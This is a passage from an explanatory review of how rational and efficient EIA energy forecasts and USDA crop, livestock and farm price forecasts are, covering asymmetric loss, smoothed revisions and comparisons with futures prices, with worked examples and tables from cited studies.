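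However, the gasoline forecasts were not strongly efficient. Of six variables tested as predictors of the errors, four had no predictive power at any horizon: consumers' expectations of gasoline prices, core inflation, attitudes to buying vehicles and general consumer sentiment. Changes in the crude oil price predicted the one-month errors, and consumers' inflation expectations predicted the errors at all five horizons. Six of the 30 tests therefore rejected efficiency, more than the one or two expected by chance at the 5 per cent level, but five of these rejections involve the same variable and largely the same shocks. The crude oil result is more convincing, and suggests that EIA adjusts its gasoline forecasts too slowly or too quickly when crude prices change, provided that the changes happened before EIA completed its forecasts.

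### When a biased forecast is the best one

A forecaster may have good reasons to prefer errors in one direction. Before a cold winter, an official may attract more criticism for forecasting too low a heating oil price than for forecasting too high a price. The loss function of Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, which Lee and Wang used for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, gives a weight of α to forecasts that are too low and 1 − α to those that are too high.

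Suppose that the loss is proportional to the size of the error, and that the forecaster considers raising the forecast f by one cent. If the outcome turns out to be above f, this saves α. If it turns out to be below f, it costs 1 − α. The forecaster should keep raising the forecast until the two balance:

α × P(Y > f) = (1 − α) × P(Y < f), so P(Y < f) = α.

If forecasts that are too low are four times as bad as forecasts that are too high by the same amount, α is 0.8 and the best forecast is deliberately high, with an 80 per cent chance that the outcome falls below it.

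With squared errors, the forecaster balances the expected sizes of the misses instead of their probabilities. Take again the price that will end at 380 cents with probability three quarters and at 460 otherwise, and suppose that forecasting too low is three times as costly, so α is 0.75. The best forecast solves

0.75 × ¼ × (460 − f) = 0.25 × ¾ × (f − 380),

which gives f = 420. The mean is 400, so this rational forecaster has an average error of −20 cents.

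The bias depends on uncertainty as well as on α. If the two possible prices were 360 and 520, the mean would still be 400, but the spread would double. The best forecast would be 440, so the bias would double too. With a fixed α, the bias should therefore shrink as the date approaches and uncertainty falls.

### Estimating the loss from the errors

The researcher can also reverse this reasoning and estimate α from the forecast errors. If the loss is proportional to the error, the estimate is the share of forecasts that were too high. If the loss is proportional to the squared error, the estimate is the total size of the errors on the high side divided by the total size of all the errors. The forecaster who said 420 was 40 cents too high three quarters of the time and 40 cents too low the rest of the time, so the estimate is 30/(30 + 10) = 0.75, the true value.

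Auffhammer (2007), in *The Rationality of EIA Forecasts under Symmetric and Asymmetric Loss*, tested EIA's annual forecasts in this framework and found strong evidence of asymmetric loss for the prices of oil, coal and gas, and for natural gas consumption, GDP and energy intensity (energy used per dollar of GDP). Climate and energy researchers often calibrate their models to these forecasts, so if EIA had deliberately biased them, the models would have the same bias.

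But some α fits any average error, so only a bias that varies with something the forecaster knew can refute rationality. Suppose that 20 annual oil price forecasts were too high in nine of the ten years after a price rise, and in five of the ten years after a price fall. The years after a rise call for an α of 0.9 and the others for 0.5, but the forecaster has only one α. The best compromise is 0.7, and the J statistic, which measures how badly it fits, is

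10 × (0.2² + 0.2²)/(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 3.81.

Rejection at the 5 per cent level requires a test statistic above 3.84. Even a difference this large would narrowly avoid rejection with 20 years of data, and EIA publishes only one *Annual Energy Outlook* a year. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster had an asymmetric loss.

### Four oil-market forecasts judged together

Forecasts of different variables can also be linked. Oil that people produce but don't use goes into storage, so if EIA underestimates demand and supply by the same amount, its forecast of stocks will still be right, and these errors may have little effect on its price forecast. Garratt and colleagues therefore tested EIA's forecasts of world demand, supply and stock withdrawals together with its forecasts of the price that American refiners pay for crude. The table shows some of the average errors for 1983–2019,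 in per cent.

| Quarter being forecast | Demand: average error | Demand: standard deviation | Oil price: average error | Oil price: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The previous one | 0.82 | 1.65 | −0.19 | 2.0 |
| The current one | 0.81 | 1.78 | −0.40 | 11.4 |
| One ahead | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.60 | 22.1 |
| Two ahead | 0.73 | 1.98 | −0.76 | 27.2 |
| Four ahead | 0.69 | 2.55 | −0.68 | 32.8 |
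| Six ahead | 0.34 | 2.75 | 7.33 | 36.0 |

EIA's forecasts of demand and supply were significantly too low, by similar amounts, at every horizon except the longest. Its forecasts of stock withdrawals and prices showed no significant bias. The price result is weak because the test would probably miss a bias of 3 per cent. With 148 quarters and errors that have a standard deviation of 22 per cent, the average error one quarter ahead has a standard error of at least 1.8 points.

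EIA's price forecasts were biased for years at a time, in different directions. They were too high until the late 1990s and again after 2010, and too low in the decade before the financial crisis, when Chinese demand was growing fast. These errors cancelled out over the whole period, as the Federal Reserve staff's inflation errors did.

Garratt and colleagues then used a joint loss function of the kind that Komunjer and Michael Owyang proposed in 2012. In its squared form, the loss from a set of errors e is

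L = ‖e‖² + (τ₁e₁ + τ₂e₂ + …) × ‖e‖,

where ‖e‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, and each variable has its own τ, which is positive if forecasting too low is the costlier mistake. With a single variable, this is the earlier loss function with α = (1 + τ)/2. With several, the cost of missing one depends on the others. Suppose that τ is 0.5 for demand and zero for the price. If the price forecast is exactly right, a demand error of +3 costs 13.5 and one of −3 costs 4.5, a difference of 9. If the price forecast is also wrong by 4, the costs are 32.5 and 17.5, a difference of 15.

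Under this loss function, Garratt and colleagues could no longer reject rationality for any of the forecasts. They found strong evidence that the errors were linked. The loss function that made the forecasts rational puts less weight on underpredicting demand and supply, and its asymmetry for oil prices changes significantly over time.

The changing asymmetry makes the explanation hard to refute. If a forecaster's preferences can reverse whenever the bias does, the test can reject the explanation only from patterns within each period, and shorter periods provide less data. It is also unclear why EIA would have feared forecasting too low a price in the 1990s, too high a price in the 2000s, and too low a price again after 2010. Forecasters who were slow to recognise changes in the market would produce the same biases.

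The bias in the demand forecasts also doesn't fit a fixed asymmetry, which should make the bias grow with the horizon, because uncertainty does. Between estimates for the previous quarter and forecasts for six quarters ahead, the standard deviation of the errors rose by two thirds while the bias fell by more than half. A bias in estimates of a quarter that has already ended suggests a problem with the data. Statistics on oil consumption are incomplete, and agencies often revise them upwards, as EIA did in 2025 with its figures for India. Garratt and colleagues measured the errors against figures available in June 2020, but they report that their results also hold with the first published figures, so later revisions can't be the whole explanation.

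The comparison with a random walk gives another reason to doubt that EIA was minimising the joint loss function that makes its forecasts rational. EIA clearly beat the random walk by mean squared error, but its advantage disappeared under the joint loss, and it did especially badly at short horizons. A forecaster minimising that loss should do better against the random walk under it than under mean squared error.

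## US crop production forecasts: smoothing or slow information

USDA also forecasts the size of the corn, soybean and wheat harvests while the crops are still growing. It has published these forecasts in the same months every year for decades, and each season ends with a final estimate, so there are many revisions to test. Researchers broadly agree that revisions in the same direction tend to follow one another, especially for corn. They disagree about whether the forecasters hold back changes they can already see or are too slow to learn about the crop.

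### How USDA forecasts a growing crop

Until July, USDA bases its corn and soybean yield forecasts (in bushels per acre) on past trends. From August to November, its National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS) makes the forecasts from surveys, and in January it publishes a final estimate after asking farmers what they harvested. Wheat forecasts run from May to August, and the final estimate comes out in September.

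NASS forecasts yields using two kinds of survey. In one, farmers report the yield they expect. NASS questioned about 14,500 producers between 25 July and 5 August 2026, according to Farm Futures' *Corn, soybeans rally after USDA yields come up short*. In the other, NASS staff count the plants and ears or pods in sample fields each month, and statisticians convert the counts into a yield using the relationship between counts and final yields over the previous 15 years. The forecasts assume normal weather for the rest of the season. Each member of a NASS board studies the results and brings an estimate to a meeting, where the board agrees on one national yield. NASS multiplies that yield by the area to be harvested to get the production forecast.

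NASS based its August 2026 corn forecast on the survey of farmers (Ibendahl's *A Pre- and Post-Report Look at the 2026 U.S. Corn Yield*, 2026). It put the yield at 180.7 bushels an acre, down from July's trend-based 183, but raised the estimate of harvested area from 87.4 to 88.6 million acres. Expected production therefore hardly changed, at 16.013 billion bushels (BNN Bloomberg's *US farmers to harvest second largest corn crop ever despite lower yields*, 2026). Corn for December delivery still rose 20.25 cents, to about $4.81 a bushel, because traders paid more attention to the low yield than to the extra acres.

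Traders watch the reports closely because people buy nearly the same amount of food whatever it costs, so a slightly smaller harvest can raise the price a lot. The price moves in response to the market surprise, the difference between USDA's figure and the average of private analysts' forecasts just before the report. Karali, Isengildina Massa and Irwin (2019) corrected for errors in measuring this surprise and found that it often explained more than 70 per cent of the price reaction in 1970–2016.

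### Revisions in the same direction

Market advisers had long complained that USDA changes its crop forecasts too slowly. In September 1999, for example, some private forecasts of the corn crop were as much as 400 million bushels below USDA's August figure of 9.561 billion, but one advisory service reported that few people expected USDA to cut its forecast by more than 200 million.

Isengildina, Irwin and Good (2006) tested this complaint in *Are Revisions to USDA Crop Production Forecasts Smoothed?*, using forecasts of the 1970–2004 corn and soybean crops. They ran Nordhaus's regression of each revision on the one before, separately for each pair of months, so that October revisions, for instance, were compared with September revisions from the same year. The slopes were all positive, ranging from 0.25 to 0.68 for corn and from 0.14 to 0.26 for soybeans. All the corn slopes were significant,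 but the soybean slopes for October and January were not.

They also found that an upward revision to the corn forecast was followed by another upward revision 79 per cent of the time, and a downward revision by another downward revision 56 per cent of the time. For soybeans, both figures were 66 per cent.

Downward revisions to the corn forecasts came in runs at least as much as upward revisions did. In a conference version of the paper that covers the crops of 1970–2002, Isengildina, Irwin and Good (2004) interpret similar results as showing that only upward revisions come in runs, but upward revisions were more common to begin with. In that version, 63 of the 99 revisions that had a predecessor were upward, or 64 per cent, and the share rose to 79 per cent after an upward revision. Downward revisions made up 36 per cent of the total but 57 per cent of those that followed a downward revision.

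The pattern was strongest between October and November. In the conference version, all 19 upward October revisions to the corn forecast were followed by another increase in November.

### What the slowness costs in accuracy

Isengildina and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by calculating how much larger each revision should have been, then recalculating the forecasts with the larger revisions. October corn revisions, for example, should have been 1.92 times as large. In 1995, USDA cut its corn forecast from 8.122 billion bushels in August to 7.832 billion in September, and the final estimate was 7.374 billion. Multiplying the September revision by its factor of 1.41 gives a forecast of 7.717 billion, which reduces the error from −6.0 to −4.6 per cent.

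Over the whole period, the larger revisions reduced the typical error by 13 per cent for corn and 3 per cent for soybeans. The October corn forecasts improved most, with their typical error falling from 3.3 to 2.6 per cent of the crop. The average reduction for corn was 0.38 percentage points, or about 60 million bushels for a crop the size of 2026's.

The researchers acknowledge that these gains are upper limits, because they estimated the factors from the same seasons they corrected. A forecaster in 1986 could have used only the earlier seasons. The pooled slope of corn revisions on previous revisions was 0.30 for the 1970–84 crops and 0.58 for the 1986–2002 crops, so a correction based on the first period would have been too small in the second.

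### Cautious farmers and noisy counts

After interviewing USDA's forecasters, Isengildina and colleagues identified two plausible sources of the slowness. Farmers tend to assess their own crops conservatively, and the procedure for converting early plant counts into yields is also conservative. In the conference version of their paper, Isengildina and colleagues had also suggested that survey errors might be responsible, because a forecaster with unreliable data should give some weight to the previous forecast, which would make successive revisions correlated.

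That last explanation does not work if the forecaster chooses the weights correctly. Suppose the yield is normally distributed around 180 bushels with a standard deviation of 10, and each month's survey measures it with an independent error of the same size. If the August survey shows 190, the rational forecast is halfway, at 185. The September survey will then show 185 on average. The rational September forecast gives equal weight to the original 180, the August 190 and the new survey, so its expected value is (180 + 190 + 185)/3 = 185. The expected revision is therefore zero, even though the forecaster responds cautiously to noisy data.

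Caution makes revisions predictable only when it is excessive. If farmers regularly report only part of an improvement in their crop, NASS can learn this from past seasons and adjust for it. NASS tries to correct the farmers' answers for known biases, but the correlations suggest it does not correct them fully.

Assuming normal weather could also cause runs of revisions in the same direction. If a dry August made a dry September more likely, a forecaster who assumed normal weather would cut the forecast in September and probably again in October. But according to research that Isengildina and colleagues cite, one month's weather is little help in predicting the next month's over the relevant periods.

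### Do big crops get bigger?

Grain traders have a saying that big crops get bigger and small crops get smaller. Isengildina, Irwin and Good (2013) examined it in *Do Big Crops Get Bigger and Small Crops Get Smaller?*, using yield forecasts for 1970–2010. They sorted the seasons by comparing each season's final yield with a trend fitted to the whole period. The table shows the average change from the August forecast to the final estimate.

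| Final yield | Corn seasons | Change (%) | Soybean seasons | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% below trend | 9 | −6.2 | 9 | −6.5 |
| Within 5% of trend | 18 | +0.7 | 22 | +1.5 |
| More than 5% above trend | 14 | +4.3 | 10 | +4.5 |

A perfectly rational forecaster's forecasts would also show the pattern that makes the saying look right. In the 400-cent market, the rational forecast starts at 400 and the price ends at 370, 390, 410 or 430. In seasons that end above 400, the final price averages 415 and the rational forecast rises by an average of 5 cents a month. These seasons end high because most of their shocks are positive, which nobody knows at the start.

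A fair test can use only what people knew at the time, so Isengildina and colleagues measured crop size by comparing each month's yield forecast with a trend fitted only to earlier years. They added this measure to the regression of revisions on past revisions. Forecasts for big crops did not tend to rise in later months, and the few significant coefficients had the opposite sign. When a corn crop looked 10 per cent above trend in September, the regression predicted a cut of about 0.4 per cent in January. USDA's weekly ratings of crop conditions, available from 1986, did not predict revisions either.

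The revisions were still correlated, with slopes of 0.26 to 0.60 for corn yields and 0.18 to 0.35 for soybean yields. But this correlation cannot help in August, when NASS makes its first forecast of the season and has not yet revised its survey figures. In September, the latest revision and crop size together explained only 11 per cent of the variation in the remaining error for corn and 1 per cent for soybeans. The share for corn rose to 42 per cent in October, when farmers were already harvesting.

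Later work reached similar conclusions. A 2014 update by Irwin, Good and John Newton, described in Virginia Tech's *How Accurate and Reliable are USDA Production Forecasts?*, showed that not all big crops had got bigger. Irwin and Good repeated the analysis in 2024 with data for 1970–2023. CME Group reports that they found yield estimates varied too much between September and January for traders to rely on the saying.

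Some analysts believe nearly the opposite about August. AgWeb's *Analyst Flags Potential Overshoot in Corn Yield Estimate And Why It Matters* cites a count by the newsletter Pro Farmer in which USDA raised its corn yield forecast in August in 17 of the past 32 years, and the final yield came in below the August figure in 15 of those 17. If the final yield were equally likely to be above or below, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 850 tries. The count may exaggerate the pattern, since analysts tend to publish rules that have worked. But if the pattern is real, USDA overreacts when it switches from the trend to farmers' reports, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that farmers are always conservative. The smoothing studies could not have detected this, because the first revision they use is September's.

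### One slope, two explanations

Goyal and Adjemian (2021) argue in *Information Rigidities in USDA Forecasts* that earlier researchers were too quick to blame smoothing. Slow information and deliberate smoothing both give Nordhaus's regression the same slope, λ, which is the weight left on the old forecast.

They regressed forecast errors on the latest revision for corn, soybean and wheat forecasts covering the 1985–2018 crops, as Coibion and Gorodnichenko did for inflation. From the slope they estimated that the weight on old information was 20 to 50 per cent for production and 5 to 45 per cent for yield, depending on the crop and month. Their individual estimates ranged from 6 per cent for the July forecast of wheat yield to 59 per cent for the June forecast, which is above the range they gave for yield.

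Isengildina and colleagues had in effect already run this regression, since subtracting one from each of their factors gives the slope that Goyal and Adjemian estimated. For example, their factor of 1.92 for October corn means that the remaining error was on average 0.92 times the revision.

| Slope of the error on the latest revision | Corn, 1970–2002 | Corn, 1985–2018 | Soybeans, 1970–2002 | Soybeans, 1985–2018 |
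|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 0.41 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| October | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| November | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The October and November estimates are close, partly because the samples overlap. The two teams disagree much more about the cause of the slope than about its size.

### A test that does not separate them

To find the cause, Goyal and Adjemian borrowed another test from Coibion and Gorodnichenko. It assumes that a smoothing forecaster chooses each forecast to keep both errors and revisions small over the rest of the season. The test regresses the forecast error on the latest revision and the one before it. Under the test's formula, smoothing should give a negative slope on the latest revision and a positive slope on the earlier one. Slow information should give a positive slope on the latest revision and a zero slope on the earlier one.

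For corn production, the slope was 0.86 on the latest revision and a statistically insignificant −0.21 on the earlier one. For soybean production, the slopes were 0.63 and −0.04. The wheat results were inconclusive. Goyal and Adjemian found no significant evidence of smoothing, and repeated this conclusion in the published article, *Information rigidities in USDA crop production forecasts* (2023).

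But a forecaster who smooths deliberately would produce the same pattern. The half-speed forecaster moves halfway to the conditional mean each month, so the expected error always equals the last revision. The slope is therefore 1 on the latest revision and 0 on the earlier one. Planning ahead changes only the speed of adjustment. If the forecaster gives equal weight to errors and revisions, and the outcome is far away, the best plan is to move about 62 per cent of the way to the conditional mean each month. The slopes are then about 0.62 and 0.

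The formula seems to predict other signs because its error term contains the current month's news. The latest revision contains the same news, so an ordinary regression misestimates the formula's slopes. To correct for this, Goyal and Adjemian used only the part of the latest revision that they could predict from another variable, which for most crops was the change in the futures price the day before the report. But that price change is also part of the current month's news, so the problem remains. A variable from before the current month would avoid this problem but would not help, because the predictable part of a smoother's next revision is a fixed fraction of the last one, and the regression could not separate the effects of the two revisions.

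Other evidence does little to distinguish smoothing from slow information. For corn production, the weight on old information fell from 49 per cent in October to 27 per cent in November, as expected if NASS's information improves during the harvest. For soybeans, however, it rose from 16 per cent in September to 28 per cent in October and stayed there. Goyal and Adjemian also reject asymmetric loss as an explanation, because the loss function they considered would make revisions and errors negatively related.

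### One board, one forecast

Slow information is also a poor explanation for a single forecaster's predictable errors, because in the theories that Goyal and Adjemian use, only the average forecast of many rational forecasters adjusts slowly. NASS's board meets to compare estimates and publishes one figure, and its members know last month's figure and how past forecasts turned out. If the board were fully rational, its revisions would not predict its errors, as in the example with the yield of 185. Slow information can explain why farmers' answers lag behind the crop, but not why the board doesn't allow for that lag.

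The board can reasonably argue that it would have to estimate the lag from a few dozen seasons, and that the lag seems to have changed over time. NASS also says it makes a new forecast each month instead of adjusting the old one. If so, the "weight on old information" describes how the figures behave, not how the board calculates them.

The dispute matters because the remedies differ. If forecasters smooth, USDA can improve its forecasts at almost no cost by telling them to revise in full. If they lack information, USDA has to pay for better data. Goyal and Adjemian suggest satellites and other remote sensing, though satellite images were already among the sources for the August corn forecast that AgWeb discusses. But USDA could make larger revisions without knowing the cause, since the factor of 1.92 for October corn is equally useful whether the delay comes from farmers or the board. Better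 data would help even if the board used its present data perfectly, because it would show changes in the crop sooner.

NASS could do more than outside researchers to settle the question, by comparing the board's figures with the survey results the board receives. If the board's figures move more slowly than the survey results, the board is smoothing. If the survey results lag, the problem lies in the farmers' answers or the plant counts, as Isengildina and colleagues concluded from their 2006 interviews. In that respect, their explanation is closer to Goyal and Adjemian's than the word "smoothing" suggests.

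### Traders allow for the slowness

Predictable revisions do less harm if forecast users can anticipate them. With the conference version's slope of 0.79, traders who see a 2 per cent increase in the October corn forecast should expect a further increase of about 1.6 per cent in November. If USDA then raises the forecast by 2.5 per cent, only about 0.9 percentage points of that increase is new information.

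In *Do Markets Correct for Smoothing in USDA Crop Production Forecasts?*, Isengildina-Massa, Karali and Irwin (2017) tested whether prices behave this way, using USDA's production forecasts for corn, soybeans and wheat, private analysts' forecasts and futures prices. They split both the revision and the market surprise into a part that past revisions predicted and a part they did not, and compared each part with the price reaction. Futures prices tended to react only to the unpredictable part, so traders seem to have accounted for the slow revisions.

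This result is probably easier to obtain than it sounds. In the 2013 yield regressions, the predictable part accounted for 5 to 44 per cent of the variance of the next revision, depending on the crop and month. When a component varies so little, a test can detect its effect on prices only if that effect is large. Still, the advisers' comments from 1999 support the same conclusion, because they had expected USDA to move only part of the way.

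If traders allow for the slowness, it cannot prevent sudden price swings, which researchers have suggested as one of its purposes. Traders who see the first half of a cut in the forecast will expect the second half and move the price at once. The slowness also does much less harm than the loss of accuracy suggests, because farmers and grain companies who go by the futures price are already using a corrected forecast. It still harms those who plan directly from USDA's figures, including USDA itself, which uses the production forecasts in its monthly supply and demand tables to forecast stocks and prices.

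## US farm price forecasts

USDA's monthly supply and demand report (WASDE) forecasts prices as well as harvests. Its crop price forecasts are for the season's average price, and its livestock price forecasts are for single quarters. Researchers can test both against actual prices and against futures prices, a benchmark that harvest forecasts lack.

### How USDA forecasts a price

USDA's analysts draw up a balance sheet for each crop, in which opening stocks, the harvest and imports must equal domestic use, exports and closing stocks. They forecast the price that would balance the two sides, so if the harvest estimate falls, they raise the price forecast enough to cut expected demand by the same amount. They make 19 monthly forecasts of each season's price for corn, soybeans and cotton, from the May before the season to the November after it, and 17 for wheat.

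USDA published its price forecasts as ranges until May 2019, when it switched to single figures. For the first quarter of 2002, for example, it forecast that slaughter cattle would sell for $66 to $68 a hundredweight (100 pounds). Virginia Tech's *How Precise and Efficient are USDA Price Forecasts?* explains that the ranges were hard to interpret because USDA did not give the probability that the price would fall inside them. *Are USDA Forecasts Optimal?*, a review of 77 studies by Isengildina Massa, Karali and Irwin (2024), reports that corn ranges published before harvest contained the final price about 50 per cent of the time, and those published after harvest 77 per cent. For soybeans the figures were 73 and 80 per cent. The ranges were about as wide in volatile times as in calm ones.

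Most researchers tested the midpoint of USDA's forecast range, which may not have been the mean. Shortages can raise crop prices more than gluts usually lower them, so the mean tends to lie above the most likely price. If USDA centred its ranges on the most likely price, the midpoints would be too low on average.

### Quarterly livestock prices

Sanders and Manfredo (2003), in *USDA Livestock Price Forecasts*, tested forecasts of cattle, hog and broiler (young chicken) prices for 81 quarters, from mid-1982 to mid-2002. They took each forecast from the report that USDA published 8 to 14 days into the quarter being forecast, so the forecasts don't overlap and USDA could see the previous quarter's market prices. Under these conditions, a rational forecaster's errors are uncorrelated from one quarter to the next.

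| | Cattle | Hogs | Broilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | not significant | not significant | −2.4% |
| Share of an error repeated in the next quarter | 0.25 | 0.18 (not significant) | 0.32 |
| Price fell inside USDA's range | 41% | 35% | 48% |
| Price fell inside an equally wide range around the previous quarter's price | 30% | 35% | 41% |

USDA's broiler forecasts were too high on average, and its errors tended to repeat. If cattle prices came out 5 per cent above the forecast in one quarter, they came out about 1.2 per cent above it in the next, so USDA should have raised its next forecast by that much. (Sanders and Manfredo advise subtracting the 1.2 per cent, but this seems to be a slip, since they also measure errors as outcome minus forecast.)

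USDA's tendency to repeat its errors made its forecasts only slightly less accurate. The last error explains about 6 per cent of the variance of the next one for cattle, where the coefficient is 0.25, and about 10 per cent for broilers, where it is 0.32. Correcting for this would have reduced the typical error by roughly 3 per cent for cattle and 5 per cent for broilers. Sanders and Manfredo suggest that the errors may have repeated because USDA had trouble modelling changes in the structure of the industry or slow price cycles. USDA was still significantly more accurate than a statistical model that used only past prices.

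USDA's forecast ranges did not contain the actual price significantly more often than ranges of the same width centred on the previous quarter's price. USDA also tended to use the same width for all three animals, although hog prices were more than twice as variable as cattle prices.

These tests used percentage changes from a year earlier, because a regression on price levels can give misleading results when prices wander. Sanders and Manfredo (2005), in *A Test of Forecast Consistency Using USDA Livestock Price Forecasts*, returned to price levels, added turkeys, eggs and milk, and extended the data to 2004. They first checked whether each price wandered or kept returning to a stable level. Where it kept returning, they ran a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression. Where it wandered, they tested whether the price and the forecast moved together in the long run with a slope of one, and then whether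 the price followed the forecast one for one in the short run. They call this a test of consistency, but it does not compare forecasts at different horizons.

The slopes for hogs, turkeys and milk were significantly below one, so those forecasts were too extreme. The hog slope was 0.87 in logarithms, and Sanders and Manfredo calculate that a user should read a forecast of $40 as $40.87. The same formula turns a forecast of $60 into about $58. With a slope below one, the hog forecasts were too low only when they were below about $47, which fits Sanders and Manfredo's earlier finding that the hog forecasts were right on average. They nevertheless interpret the positive intercepts as a sign that USDA's forecasts were too low.

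Cattle forecasts had the opposite fault. Their long-run slope was 1.23, because USDA forecast too high a price at the bottom of the price cycle, as in 1985, and too low a price at the top, as in 2003. This estimate is fragile because it depends on so few cycles, and in the short run the cattle forecasts mostly moved one for one with prices. The published version, *Rationality of U.S. Department of Agriculture Livestock Price Forecasts* (2007), reports that the forecasts for hogs, turkeys, eggs and milk were biased, badly scaled and tended to repeat past errors. Hog forecasts had passed the test for repeated errors in 2003, so the result for a single commodity depends partly on the method.

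No and Salassi (2008), in *A Sequential Rationality and Efficiency Test of U.S. Department of Agriculture*, applied the same steps to USDA's estimates of the previous month's prices for rice, wheat and soybeans. These estimates tended to be too high. "Sequential" in the title refers to the order of the tests, not to successive forecasts of one outcome.

### Revisions to the season-average price

In *Smoothing in USDA's Commodity Forecasts*, Isengildina, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) ran Nordhaus's regression on monthly revisions to every line of the balance sheets for corn, cotton, soybeans and wheat, for the seasons from 1984/85 to 2011/12. Successive price revisions were positively correlated for all four crops, though the corn result was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Revisions to forecasts of production, exports and closing stocks were also positively correlated. The only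 significant negative correlation was for wheat fed to animals, where λ was −0.08.

They then tried to correct the forecasts. For each month of the cycle, they estimated how far the forecast had eventually moved for every 1 per cent of the first revision, and scaled new revisions to match. They based each estimate only on earlier seasons, starting with the 18 seasons up to 2001/02, and tested the corrected forecasts over the next ten. The correction made the average price forecast worse for every crop.

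| Crop | λ for price revisions | Increase in the typical price error after correction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Cotton | 0.16 | 1.05 |
| Soybeans | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Wheat | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The forecasts may have been smoothed even though the correction failed. With 18 seasons, a regression of one month's revision on the previous month's has a standard error of about 1/√18, or 0.24. The gain from correcting with the true λ is proportional to λ², which is 0.04 if λ is 0.2. The loss from using an estimate of λ is proportional to the square of its standard error, which is about 0.06. On average, the correction would therefore make the forecasts worse until there were about 25 seasons of data, assuming λ never changes.

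The researchers found breaks in the corn series, mostly around 1995, but using only the data after the break increased the corn price error by another 0.41 points. Wheat, corn and cotton prices each spiked at least once after 2005, so the corrections were estimated on calmer years than the ones they were applied to. For October soybean production, only one of the 16 versions of the correction helped, and with so many attempts that may well be luck.

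Correlations of this size could come from stale prices. If a price jumps in the middle of a month and stays there, that month's average shows half the jump and the next month's average shows the rest. The economist Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that, for a price whose changes are unpredictable, successive changes in its monthly average have a correlation of about 0.25. If USDA's analysts based their view of the coming months on the latest monthly average, λ would be near 0.25 even if they held nothing back. Their forecasts would still be inefficient, because futures prices are available every day.

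### Forecasts that overreact

Isengildina Massa and colleagues found smoothing in most of the USDA series that researchers have tested for it, including sugar, cotton and closing stocks of grain. Researchers found signs of overreaction in the three main exceptions, which were some forecasts of farm income, long-term projections of cattle exports, and forecasts of beef, pork and broiler production. The evidence on meat differs because Sanders and Manfredo found that those forecasts were too extreme, not that their revisions reversed.

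Forecasts of net farm income may be prone to overreaction because net income is a small difference between two large numbers, receipts and expenses. Suppose that farms receive $500 billion and spend $400 billion. If analysts raise their estimate of receipts by 2 per cent because of an unreliable early figure, their forecast of net income rises by 10 per cent, then falls back when better data arrive. Errors in receipts and expenses account for most of the errors in forecasts of net cash income. But a rational forecaster would discount such noise in the data.

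Isengildina Massa and colleagues did not combine the 77 studies statistically because the studies differ too much in their methods, periods and commodities. Bias appeared in 63 per cent of corn analyses, 38 per cent of wheat analyses and 33 per cent of soybean analyses, and the most common bias was forecasting too low. Where researchers compared USDA forecasts with a benchmark, USDA did at least as well in 94 per cent of the analyses for corn, 85 per cent for soybeans and 83 per cent for wheat. Many of these analyses cover the same reports in the same years, so there are fewer independent results than analyses.

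### Futures prices as a rival forecast

A futures contract fixes a price today for delivery in a later month. Because traders lose money when they are wrong, many economists treat the futures price as the best private forecast available. It may differ slightly from the mean expected price, since traders may demand a reward for taking on risk.

An analyst can forecast the season-average farm price from futures prices by taking the contract price for each month, adjusting it for the usual gap between futures and farm prices, and weighting each month by the share of the crop that farmers normally sell in it. USDA's Economic Research Service does this in *Season-Average Price Forecasts*, which presents the results alongside the official WASDE forecasts.

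In 2015, Linwood Hoffman and colleagues compared WASDE corn price forecasts with several futures benchmarks in 16 periods of the forecasting cycle, using data for 1980–2012. WASDE was more accurate in nine periods, according to Virginia Tech, but the difference was statistically significant in only four, according to Isengildina Massa and colleagues. By chance alone, WASDE would be expected to lead in about eight periods, and about one difference would be significant. Four significant results exceed that, but the results are not independent because the 16 periods cover the same seasons and share many of the same shocks.

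Combining USDA's forecast with the futures price reduced the errors by an average of 12 to 16 per cent. If two forecasts have errors of the same size with a correlation of r, the squared error of their average is (1 + r)/2 times that of either one. A reduction of 12 to 16 per cent in the typical error implies an r of only about 0.4 to 0.55, so the two forecasts contained quite different information. USDA's analysts could have looked up the futures price, so their forecast was not strongly efficient.

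Researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between USDA's hog and cattle forecasts and futures prices in 1980–1991, but futures were significantly more accurate for hogs at horizons under six months in 1997–2003. A 2010 study by Evelyn Colino and Scott Irwin found that forecasts from USDA and university economists still contained some information that hog and cattle futures prices did not. Isengildina Massa and colleagues suggest that USDA could adopt futures-based forecasts where an active market exists and spend the savings elsewhere.

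The result of comparing USDA's forecasts with futures prices can depend on which day's futures price the researcher uses. Futures prices often jump when USDA publishes a report, as corn did in August 2026. The closing price after the report therefore includes information traders have just got from USDA, while a price from a week earlier misses a week of news that USDA may have had. The monthly average mixes prices from before and after the report. The close on the day before the report is the fairest choice for judging whether USDA adds anything to what traders know, although USDA's analysts have by then seen new survey data that traders haven't. A farmer choosing between the two forecasts after the report would want the post-report price.

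### A government that dislikes overpredicting

Siddhartha Bora, Ani Katchova and Todd Kuethe asked in 2020 whether USDA's forecasts are too low because the agency prefers them that way. Using data for 1988–2018, they concluded that USDA is averse to overpredicting net cash income early in the forecasting process, and that it considers overpredicting worse than underpredicting for the prices and yields of corn, soybeans and wheat. This corresponds to an α below one half in the loss function used for energy prices.

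A deliberate margin like this should shrink as the season goes on and uncertainty falls. A bias concentrated in the early income forecasts fits this pattern.

The evidence on prices is more limited. Isengildina Massa and colleagues summarize the results as showing that season-average forecasts were too low for soybeans but unbiased for corn and wheat. The balance sheet also complicates the explanation that analysts deliberately forecast low. If they forecast a low yield, the smaller harvest raises the price they should forecast. To err on the low side for price as well, they would have to offset that increase and then lower the forecast further.

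Isengildina Massa and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that USDA may underestimate long-run growth. Volatile years could help to distinguish this from deliberately low forecasts, because a deliberate margin should widen when uncertainty rises and an error from misjudging the trend should not. The broiler forecasts were too high for two decades, which doesn't fit a general dislike of overpredicting.

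### Forecasts for the next twelve months

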